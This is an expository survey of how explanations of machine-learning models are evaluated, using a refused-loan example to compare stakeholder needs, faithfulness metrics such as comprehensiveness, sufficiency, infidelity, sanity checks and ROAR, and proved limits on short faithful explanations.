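# Evaluating Explanations of AI Models: Faithfulness, Understanding and Usefulness

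## What explanations are for, and three ways to judge them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that looks for ways to tell people why a model produced an output, or how it behaves in general. In machine learning, a program adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit past examples, so nobody writes the decision rules. People need explanations because the resulting model can be accurate but too complicated for anyone, including its builders, to follow from input to output. An explanation is any account meant to help a person understand the model, such as a chart, a sentence or a list of similar cases. It can fail by misdescribing the model, by being too hard for its reader to understand, or by not helping the reader do the task better.

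Not every AI system needs an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people can do without one when errors do little harm, or when a system has been studied and used long enough to be trusted. They give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that people need explanations when they want something from a system that they cannot fully write down as a target or a test. For example, a bank may want its lending model to be fair but be unable to list every way it could be unfair. An explanation gives someone a chance to spot the ways that nobody listed.

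### One refused loan, four readers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan based on the output of a model made of several hundred decision trees. The bank's staff could truthfully report different things depending on who is asking: the feature that mattered most according to a local approximation of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes after the fact.

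The applicant wants to know the main reasons for the decision and what she could do to get a different one next time. The loan officer has to stand behind the decision and wants to know whether the model's advice is sound in this case. The financial regulator that supervises the bank cares less about one file than about how the model treats applicants as a whole and whether that complies with the law. The engineer who built the model wants to find where it goes wrong. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a 2019 paper by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, considers a similar group and matches each person to a different method. The officer sees earlier applicants who resembled this one, the applicant learns which features of her profile stood in the way of approval, and a bank executive gets a simpler stand-in model that shows the overall pattern. These methods are not interchangeable, because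 a list of similar borrowers gives the applicant nothing to act on, and advice to pay down a credit card doesn't help the regulator check for discrimination.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, turned this observation into a general account. They distinguish five classes of stakeholder, meaning people or bodies with their own reason to want an explanation. Loan officers are "users", applicants are "affected parties", and the engineer and the supervisor fall under "developers" and "regulators". The fifth class is the deployer, here the bank itself, which wants its staff to accept the system and its lawyers to be content with it. From more than 100 publications Langer and colleagues collected the aims that each class is supposed to have:

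| Stakeholder | In the loan case | Two typical aims |
|---|---|---|
| User | Loan officer | A usable system; trust that matches its reliability |
| Developer | Engineer | Checking that the model works as intended; better performance |
| Affected party | Applicant | Fairness; ethical treatment |
| Deployer | Bank | Acceptance by staff; legal compliance |
| Regulator | Supervisor | Trustworthy systems; someone to hold accountable |

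On this view, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps its reader meet such an aim. A method yields information, the information changes what the reader understands, and the new understanding helps to meet the aim. Circumstances affect the last two steps. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between a system being fair and someone being able to tell whether it is. An explanation might show the applicant that the model marks down her neighbourhood, which tells her something about the model's fairness but doesn't make it any fairer. Their list needs some caution, because most of the publications behind it assert that explanations serve these aims, and only a few tested whether they do.

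Readers of explanations can also have conflicting aims. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) points out that a lender may worry about applicants who understand the score well enough to game it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the explanations most useful to a refused applicant are also the most useful to anyone trying to game the score. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what EU data protection law requires of explanations, had to stipulate that its imaginary bank gives truthful explanations, because the bank's interests may differ from the customer's.

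### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts removed, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula with only a few terms to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. SHAP, the best-known alternative, divides a prediction among the input's features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. For images, attributions are usually shown as a heatmap that colours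 the regions with the most influence.

A rationale selects part of the input, such as two sentences in a loan file, without assigning it numerical scores. A counterfactual describes a changed input that would have led to a different output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had held two fewer open accounts. Explanation by similar past cases compares the present applicant with earlier ones who had similar files.

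Two other kinds of explanation apply mainly to large neural networks. A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. A model that advised refusing an applicant might write that her debts were high for her income, but this text may not describe the computation that produced the advice. A mechanistic explanation describes that computation directly, in terms of the network's components. An engineer might report that one internal feature becomes active whenever a file mentions missed payments, and that suppressing it raises the score.

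Each kind of explanation answers some questions but not others, and readers do not easily notice which. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people without machine-learning training three explanations of one credit decision: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves plotting how the score would change as one feature varied. They then asked four questions about the applicant. No single explanation could answer all four.

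| Question about Alex's score | SHAP attribution | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors mattered most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did a given factor count for or against him? | Yes | No | No |
| Would raising that factor raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could he change to reach a score of 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants seldom concluded that the answer was missing, and instead made one up. Seven of the nine assumed that the features named in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine inferred importance from the shape of the curves. In a later online experiment, people who saw only an attribution or only the curves, with a short note on what it showed, answered 49.3% and 40.1% of the questions correctly, respectively. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was that the explanation didn't provide enough information to tell.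 The readers who do worst are often those the bank most needs to reach. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP suits developers, and that lay people are unsure what to make of it.

Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a model after training. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes such a model for credit decisions. It groups the applicant's data into meaningful subscales, scores each one, and adds up the results, and a reader can inspect every step. The design won a recognition award in a public challenge associated with the credit-scoring company FICO. However, a simple form doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model. Ribeiro and colleagues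 observe that nobody can take in a linear formula when hundreds of features contribute to it, even though every weight is visible.

### Four qualities that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is faithful. Understanding is what a reader can show she knows about the model afterwards, which may differ from what she thinks she knows. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, separate perceived from observed understanding because people who misjudge how well they know a system may use it too much or too little. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves a reader's performance on a task she has to do.

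In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the first two. Their example is a program trained on human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. It learns to produce what a person would say, so its text is plausible, but nothing ensures that the text describes what the other model did. If a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend mistakes this text for the model's actual reasoning, its persuasiveness makes the mistake more harmful. For this reason, their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

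Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that people should not rate faithfulness. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model works, so they can only judge whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that one counterexample is not enough to call a method unfaithful, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and will mislead on some input. It is better to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs, although different formulas for measuring this can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They hold models described as readable by design to the same standard. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each word when processing the others, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

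An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other three. A printout of every branch of the bank's several hundred trees would be perfectly faithful, but the applicant would not find it convincing, understand it or be able to use it. Zhong (2026) makes the general point in *GFGE* that making a model's workings visible does not ensure that the recipient understands them. The text-writing program's explanation is plausible but has none of the other three qualities.

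It is harder to picture an explanation that provides only understanding. Imagine that a bank's model scores customers by age, but an explanation attributes the scores to their email provider, which correlates with age among those customers. A reader who finds this explanation absurd could still use it to predict most refusals correctly, so she has learned something about the model's behaviour. But the explanation is false, and an applicant who switches provider will still be refused. Stumpf and colleagues would call this shallow understanding, like a driver's understanding of a car rather than a mechanic's.

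Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a heatmap that is useful without being faithful. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users who see highlighted punctuation become suspicious and overrule the model, so they perform better even though they have learned nothing true about how it works. The example does not fully separate usefulness from plausibility, since the heatmap helps users by looking plausible only when the model is right.

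Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, do not accept that the qualities are this independent. They agree that an explanation can be easy to follow and unfaithful, or the reverse, but argue that a useful one needs a minimum of both, and that it has to be plausible before anyone can make sense of it. The second claim looks wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on religion. The explanation was implausible but easy to understand, and the developers realized from it that the data were flawed. Whether usefulness requires faithfulness depends on the task. The invented heatmap is enough for a person who only has to decide when to overrule the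 model, but it would not help a developer find the cause of an error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a developer may correct the wrong thing if the explanation is unfaithful.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing explanations by how closely each test resembles real use, and readers need to know their scheme to understand most later work.

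The cheapest tests involve no people. A researcher chooses a measurable proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a formula, and computes it. These tests suit immature methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Their weakness is that the proxy may not match what people find clear. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, and a researcher can't calculate which of the two a loan officer would find clearer.

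If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness, tests of it also belong at this level. One such test replaces a network's weights with random numbers. If a method still returns the same explanation, it has explained nothing about the network. This result dates from 2018, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to current work on network internals. Pinto and Paquette think computation alone can measure little beyond stability, meaning whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. That understates what computation can do, since the random-weights test can rule out a method without human judges.

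At the middle level, lay people do simplified tasks, so researchers can recruit many participants without paying for experts' time. Researchers may ask participants which of two explanations is better, which comes close to measuring plausibility. They may also ask participants to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or to say what change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). These tasks leave out the actual job, including its stakes and the knowledge that professionals bring to it. Pinto and Paquette had this problem with their questionnaire about a network that detects students gaming an algebra tutoring program. Participants matched patterns in coloured grids against the network's filters, and could answer correctly without understanding what the network was for.

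The most expensive level tests explanations with the intended users doing their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients or loan officers deciding on applications. It takes specialists' time and careful design, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want each experiment to use a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people would have helped. These experiments provide the only direct evidence of usefulness, but they are poor evidence of faithfulness, because Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation heatmap would pass. Results from one hospital or bank also may not carry over to another.

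Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that the levels would support one another, with results from real tasks showing which simplified tasks and computed measures researchers should trust. Eight years later, the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues included a preliminary count of nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. In the same report, Stumpf complained that many studies in the field never test their explanations on people.

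## Computational tests of faithfulness

A researcher can test an explanation without human participants by treating it as a prediction about the model and running the model again to see whether the prediction holds. If a feature attribution for a refused loan gives most of the weight to missed payments, deleting them from the applicant's file should change the refusal score substantially. The researcher needs only the model, the input and a rule for altering the input.

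*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes two ways to test faithfulness computationally. Some explanations, such as LIME's short formula, produce their own output, so researchers can measure how far it is from the model's output over a set of inputs. Most attributions and rationales produce no output, so researchers alter the features marked as important and measure how the model responds. These tests differ in how they alter the input and how they score the response.

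### The formulas

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, such as the refusal score of applicant x. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two measures for a rationale R in text.

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being favourable, and the rationale consists of two sentences from the review. If deleting those sentences lowers the probability to 0.40, comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.50, and the model depended on them. If running the model on the two sentences alone gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and the sentences are nearly enough to produce the original prediction. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

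To apply these measures to an attribution, the researcher takes its highest-scoring features as the rationale. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the measurement for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. They also compare rationales with passages that people marked, but they treat this as a measure of plausibility. They say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

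In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) test the attribution's numerical values, not just which features rank highest.

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. The term φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature, which is the fall in the score that the attributions predict. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. Yeh and colleagues also measure stability, which they call sensitivity, but an explanation that is the same for every input gets the best possible result, so stability can't substitute for faithfulness.

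Deletion and insertion curves use an attribution's whole ranking of features. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes features in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an input stripped of information, such as a blurred copy of a photograph, and restores the features in the same order. Here a larger area is better. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops in the score as features are removed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) still uses it.

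### One refusal, scored several ways

Suppose a bank scores applicants on three factors and refuses anyone who scores above 0.7. Having factor A, factor B or both adds 0.6 to the score, and having factor C adds 0.3. An applicant has all three, so she scores 0.9 and the bank refuses her. One explanation gives A as the reason, and another gives C.

| Rationale | Score with the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
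|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A is more faithful than C by sufficiency but less faithful by comprehensiveness. A supports more of the score by itself, but deleting it does not change the score because B remains and has the same effect.

Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, still leave the three factors tied at 0.3. They average what each factor contributes over every order in which the three could be added. C always contributes 0.3. A contributes 0.6 if it is added before B and nothing if it is added after, which averages to 0.3, and the same goes for B.

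The difference between A and C matters to the applicant. If she clears only C, her score falls to 0.6 and she gets the loan, but if she clears only A, it stays at 0.9 and she is still refused. The sufficiency score ranks A first, even though A by itself would give her a score of 0.6, which is below the threshold for refusal. A researcher who tested the decision instead of the score would find that no single factor is enough to cause the refusal and that C is the only one whose removal prevents it.

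Infidelity depends on which removals the researcher tries. If she removes one factor at a time, the true falls are 0, 0 and 0.3, so an attribution with exactly those numbers has an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values score 0.06. If she gives equal weight to all seven ways of removing one, two or three factors, the Shapley values score 0.05 and the other attribution scores 0.10. Yeh and colleagues prove that when the test removes single features, the best possible attribution comes from occlusion, a simple method that also removes features one at a time. They prove that the Shapley values are the best possible attribution when the test removes groups of features with a particular set of weights. A developer who is free to choose the removals can therefore choose which attribution scores best.

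The insertion and deletion curves also give conflicting results. If the factors are ranked A, C, B, the score goes 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 on insertion and 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0 on deletion. Both average 0.6, which is the best possible result on insertion but the worst possible on deletion, where lower is better.

### Resetting the weights

The random-weights test is cruder than these measures and serves mainly to rule methods out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reset the weights of image classifiers to random values layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so if its heatmaps look the same as those of a network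 trained on the true labels, they cannot have been showing such a relation in either network.

Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, also passed both. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap whatever the weights were. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model.

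Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, fell in between. The rank correlation with the original heatmap, computed on signed values, dropped to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers. But a viewer could still make out the bird in the heatmap after they had randomized several blocks of layers, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change.

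Later work made the failures harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treated the choice of task as a possible confounder and constructed tasks on which Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients under modified checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) noted that some of its results depended on how the random weights were drawn.

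Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation measures, lists versions that reset the whole network, one layer, or successive layers from either end, and another that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reset the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. It calls the test a complementary diagnostic because of published objections to randomizing from the top. Caution is reasonable here because the lower layers kept their trained weights, so a map that draws mostly on those layers could stay the same and still reflect what the network learned. To avoid this problem, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets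 ten layers chosen at random, and it also checks that heatmaps change when the image's pixels are shuffled.

Passing this test proves much less than failing it. A method that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass because its heatmaps would change with the weights, even though they would be noise.

### Deleting inputs and retraining

All the formulas above share a weakness because deletion creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. A photograph with grey patches in place of the bird is abnormal, and an applicant with no recorded income may not resemble any real applicant. If the score falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence the model used, or it may be that the model handles strange inputs badly.

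Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. In ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the original fall came from the first classifier's unfamiliarity with damaged photographs.

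Their remedy is RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. The researcher removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in both the training and test images, trains a network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method is supposed to be. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared every method with random removal. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation never did better than random removal and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, did far better.

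ROAR retrains the model to make the test more realistic, but this means it tests a different model from the one being explained. If factors A and B always occur together in the bank's files, a model retrained without A will use B and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate A as unimportant, although the original model may have relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a feature's importance until all its substitutes are removed too, and they suggest removing features in several steps and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

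*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version from a 2026 workshop) later reported a more damaging result. Blurring a finished heatmap uses no information about the model, so it cannot make the heatmap more faithful. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to remove some of its distortions, the counts were 78 and 76. These figures count only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small. The pattern held across three sets of images, although Grad-CAM gave no clear result.

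The reason seems to be the shape of the removed areas. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing half of a picture without using any knowledge of the model, either as pixels scattered at random or as one random rectangle. After retraining on photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, because the neighbours of a missing pixel carry much of the same information. Blurring turns scattered dots into solid patches, which gives the same advantage as the rectangle. Part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come from the shape of their heatmaps, since Hooker and colleagues remarked that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

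Song and colleagues also give an example that can be checked by hand. Each picture has two pixels, on or off at random, and the correct label is whatever the first pixel shows. One attribution marks the pixel that the model is supposed to rely on, which is sometimes the first and sometimes the second. A second attribution always marks the first pixel, so it contains no information about the model. It still gets a better ROAR result, because removing the first pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label. A good ROAR result may therefore reflect the data and provide little information about the model, so researchers who still use the test need other evidence alongside it.

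### Data with known answers

Researchers can use synthetic data to test explanations against known informative features. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 uninformative features first. Under ordinary deletion, accuracy began to fall quickly, which made the ranking look good. Under ROAR, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) had been removed, which correctly indicated that the ranking was poor.

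That is good evidence against deletion without retraining, at least in this setting. But a ranking that is correct for the data is correct for the model only if the model learned what the designer intended. A linear model with 16 inputs probably did. A large network trained on artificial data may learn to predict the right label in a different way, and an accurate explanation of the network would then be marked wrong.

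*XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark of this general kind, named after the unit tests programmers use to check small pieces of software. It justifies the approach by noting that the usual metrics give only a rough indication of how one method compares with another. In most cases no metric can measure how good a method is in absolute terms, because the true attributions are unknown.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* tests explanations for consistency, which can reveal contradictions without a known right answer. If an attribution gives feature J more weight than feature K, changing J should move the model's output more than changing K by the same amount. The faithfulness score is the share of test inputs on which this holds for the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features. The paper also applies checks to a group of models, such as whether the outputs of two models with the same top-ranked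 feature move in the same direction when that feature changes. All these checks rely on altered inputs, so the problem of unfamiliar cases remains.

### Why the tests disagree

Researchers have known for some years that faithfulness metrics conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and colleagues tested several popular metrics in 2020 and found that they correlated only weakly with each other. A method that came first on one metric often came last on another, and some results depended heavily on undocumented settings. This may mean that the metrics measure faithfulness poorly. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, found some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

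Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement has another source. They break a faithfulness test into three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), what counts in the explanation's favour on each input (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation). They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

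| Criterion | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The predicted change is close to the real one | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features set to a baseline | Larger summed attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | One comparison |
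| Area over the perturbation curve | Growing sets of top features, disturbed | The score falls | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to the top features | The score moves, up or down | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion curve | Growing sets of top features, restored | The score is high | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to all the other features | The score stays put | Mean |

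The framework covers only tests that leave the model as it is, so ROAR falls outside it, and resetting the weights would too.

They argue from the table that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but nobody can check its accuracy until its claim is definite, and the usual formats don't specify one. A rationale might mean "the output depends on this" or "this is enough to produce the output". An attribution might be a forecast of how the score will change, a ranking, or just a way of picking the top few features. On this view, sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different quantities, so better measurement will never make them agree.

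The loan example supports this. Its score has no noise, its formula is fully known, and every combination of the three factors could describe a real applicant, so measurement error can't explain why the tests disagree. Both results are true, since A supports more of the score by itself and only C's removal lowers it. Shanklin and colleagues prove the same thing for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They construct a score with four features and three attributions for it, and each criterion ranks a different attribution first. Yeh and colleagues similarly prove that two standard methods are each exactly right about a different set of removals.

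This argument doesn't cover every case, though. Blurring a heatmap without looking at the model doesn't make it more faithful in any reasonable sense of the word, so a test that scores the blurred heatmap higher is a bad measure. Shanklin and colleagues don't address this problem because they leave ROAR aside.

Unfamiliar inputs are a harder case. If everyone agrees that the question is how much a model relied on a bird's beak, and the answer changes with the colour of the patch used to cover the beak, then the patch is a source of error. One could reply that a deletion test with grey patches correctly measures how the model responds to photographs full of them, and that only the choice of comparisons is at fault, but hardly anyone looks at a heatmap of a bird to learn that. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this when they say that the choice of what to put in place of a removed feature can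 be either a source of error or part of the question being asked. This concession is broad, because seven of their eight criteria involve removing, replacing or disturbing particular features, and the eighth, infidelity, usually does too.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) contains both kinds of disagreement. It tests attributions for 116 internal features of a language model by altering the features and observing the effect. SHAP's scores correlated moderately with how much a feature mattered (0.256), but not with the direction of its effect (−0.054, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The weights of a simple linear classifier did correlate with direction (0.410). Claims about a feature's importance are separate from claims about the direction of its effect, and a method can be right about one and useless for the other. Measured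 faithfulness about importance also fell when the experiment altered the features at every word of the text instead of only at the word being explained. The claim was the same in both versions, but the second tested it less well, so this disagreement is ordinary measurement error.

When two metrics disagree, a researcher can often find out whether they measure different things or one of them is faulty. If they disagree on a small model where she can calculate everything exactly, they are measuring different things, and she has to decide which one she wants. If a metric improves when she degrades the explanation, or changes with a setting unrelated to the claim, the metric is faulty and she should repair or drop it. The published evidence contains clear cases of both problems, but it does not establish what share of the disagreement between metrics comes from each.

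Combining the scores is a poor solution because it can hide the difference that matters to the applicant. In the loan example, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is −0.3 for both A and C. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several dissimilar metrics and reporting where they disagree. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise concludes that no single metric is enough for every task. This is sound advice for comparing methods in general, but a bank that has to send an applicant one explanation needs to choose which one to send.

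Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing the test according to what the reader will take the explanation to claim, and they try this on US credit notices. An applicant who reads "factor C" as the problem to fix is relying on what happens when C is removed, so comprehensiveness is the appropriate test, ideally applied to the decision as well as the score. An engineer who wants to know which factor can raise the score most on its own should use sufficiency, and she would start with A or B.

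## Proved limits on explanations that are both short and faithful

A deletion test can show that one explanation misdescribes one model, but not whether a better method would have succeeded. A mathematical proof can settle that question for a whole class of explanations, but only under its assumptions. Its relevance therefore depends mainly on how closely those assumptions match the explanations people actually receive.

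### The shortest program

Proofs about the length of explanations need a measure of how complicated a model is. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which mathematicians introduced in the 1960s. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters but low complexity, because one line of code with a loop prints it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. For a model, the object is its outputs for every possible input. The number of weights is a poor measure of complexity because a network with a billion weights might have learned something trivial, such as refusing everyone under 25.

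The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. A bigger drawback is that no general procedure can calculate the complexity. Anyone can find an upper limit by writing a program, but proving that no shorter program exists is usually impossible.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. He proves that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed margin, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they matched on every input, the program that computes the explanation would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

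"At least one input" may mean exactly one. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with three missed payments, except one applicant whose file is a random string of 1,000 bits. Describing the exception takes about 1,000 bits, so an explanation that leaves it out is much simpler and still right about every other possible applicant.

Rao also looks at how the length of an explanation grows when some error is acceptable, for models whose output can't change faster than a set rate. One way to describe such a model is to divide the space of inputs into small boxes and record one output for each. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, the output changes by no more than the distance moved, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Two inputs then need 64 boxes, and ten inputs need about a trillion. These counts come from one crude method, so they don't rule out a shorter description. Rao also states a lower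 limit for every model of this kind, but it can't be right as stated, because a model that always returns 0.5 meets the conditions and can be explained perfectly in one short sentence.

### Why a good model may need a long explanation

Rao's theorem takes the model's complexity as given and offers no reason why a good model has to be complex. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, supply one by bringing in the difficulty of the task. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They then prove, for explanations of a model's response to each input:

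expected log perplexity + expected length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the right answer − small terms

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the right answer. It is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to that answer. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. The complexity of the right answer is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into that answer. The small terms are a constant and a term that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

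The proof uses data compression. Someone who has the explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to encode the right answer, with shorter codes for more likely outputs. An output with a probability of 1/8 needs about 3 bits. The explanation and the code form a program that produces the answer, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

Suppose the right answers to a set of questions have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, and ignore the small terms. At 7 bits per character, the bound gives these lengths:

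| Average log perplexity | Shortest possible average explanation |
|---|---|
| 9,000 bits (poor model) | 1,000 bits, about 140 characters |
| 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits, about 710 characters |
| 1,000 bits (good model) | 9,000 bits, about 1,290 characters |

The better the model, the longer the explanation has to be, but 1,290 characters is only about 280 words, which is short enough to read easily. The bound is never much more than the length of the answer, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. The bound could be large for a picture with millions of pixels, but it puts no real limit on an explanation of one loan refusal, because the answer there is just "approve" or "refuse".

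The bound is stronger for an explanation of the whole model. Suzuki and Wang point out that such an explanation must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation for any single input. Their argument gives a larger bound if a list of questions counts as a single input. Imagine a model that correctly gives the populations of 10,000 towns, where each figure takes 17 bits and follows no pattern. The shortest program for the full list is then about 170,000 bits long. If the model gives every figure with near certainty, its log perplexity is close to zero, so a completely faithful explanation in effect has to contain every fact the model has learned, which takes roughly 170,000 bits, or 24,000 characters, for the populations alone.

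However, only the predictable part of a complex answer makes the explanation longer. If the right output is a record of 10,000 coin tosses, its complexity is about 10,000 bits. Even the best possible model has a log perplexity of 10,000 bits, and "it tosses a fair coin 10,000 times" explains that model completely. Suzuki and Wang consider the worry that complexity and log perplexity might be close, and reply that in general they are not.

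It is hard to establish how much of this applies to real systems because, as Suzuki and Wang accept, nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic task. Their evidence that it is high is that no program wrote acceptable text before large language models did. They also compare the size of models with how fast people read. The code and weights of a publicly released model are a completely faithful explanation of it. But a model with a billion weights, which is small for 2026, takes up 16 billion bits, and a person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through only about 4 billion bits a year. The weights are therefore too long to be a readable explanation, though a much shorter faithful one may exist.

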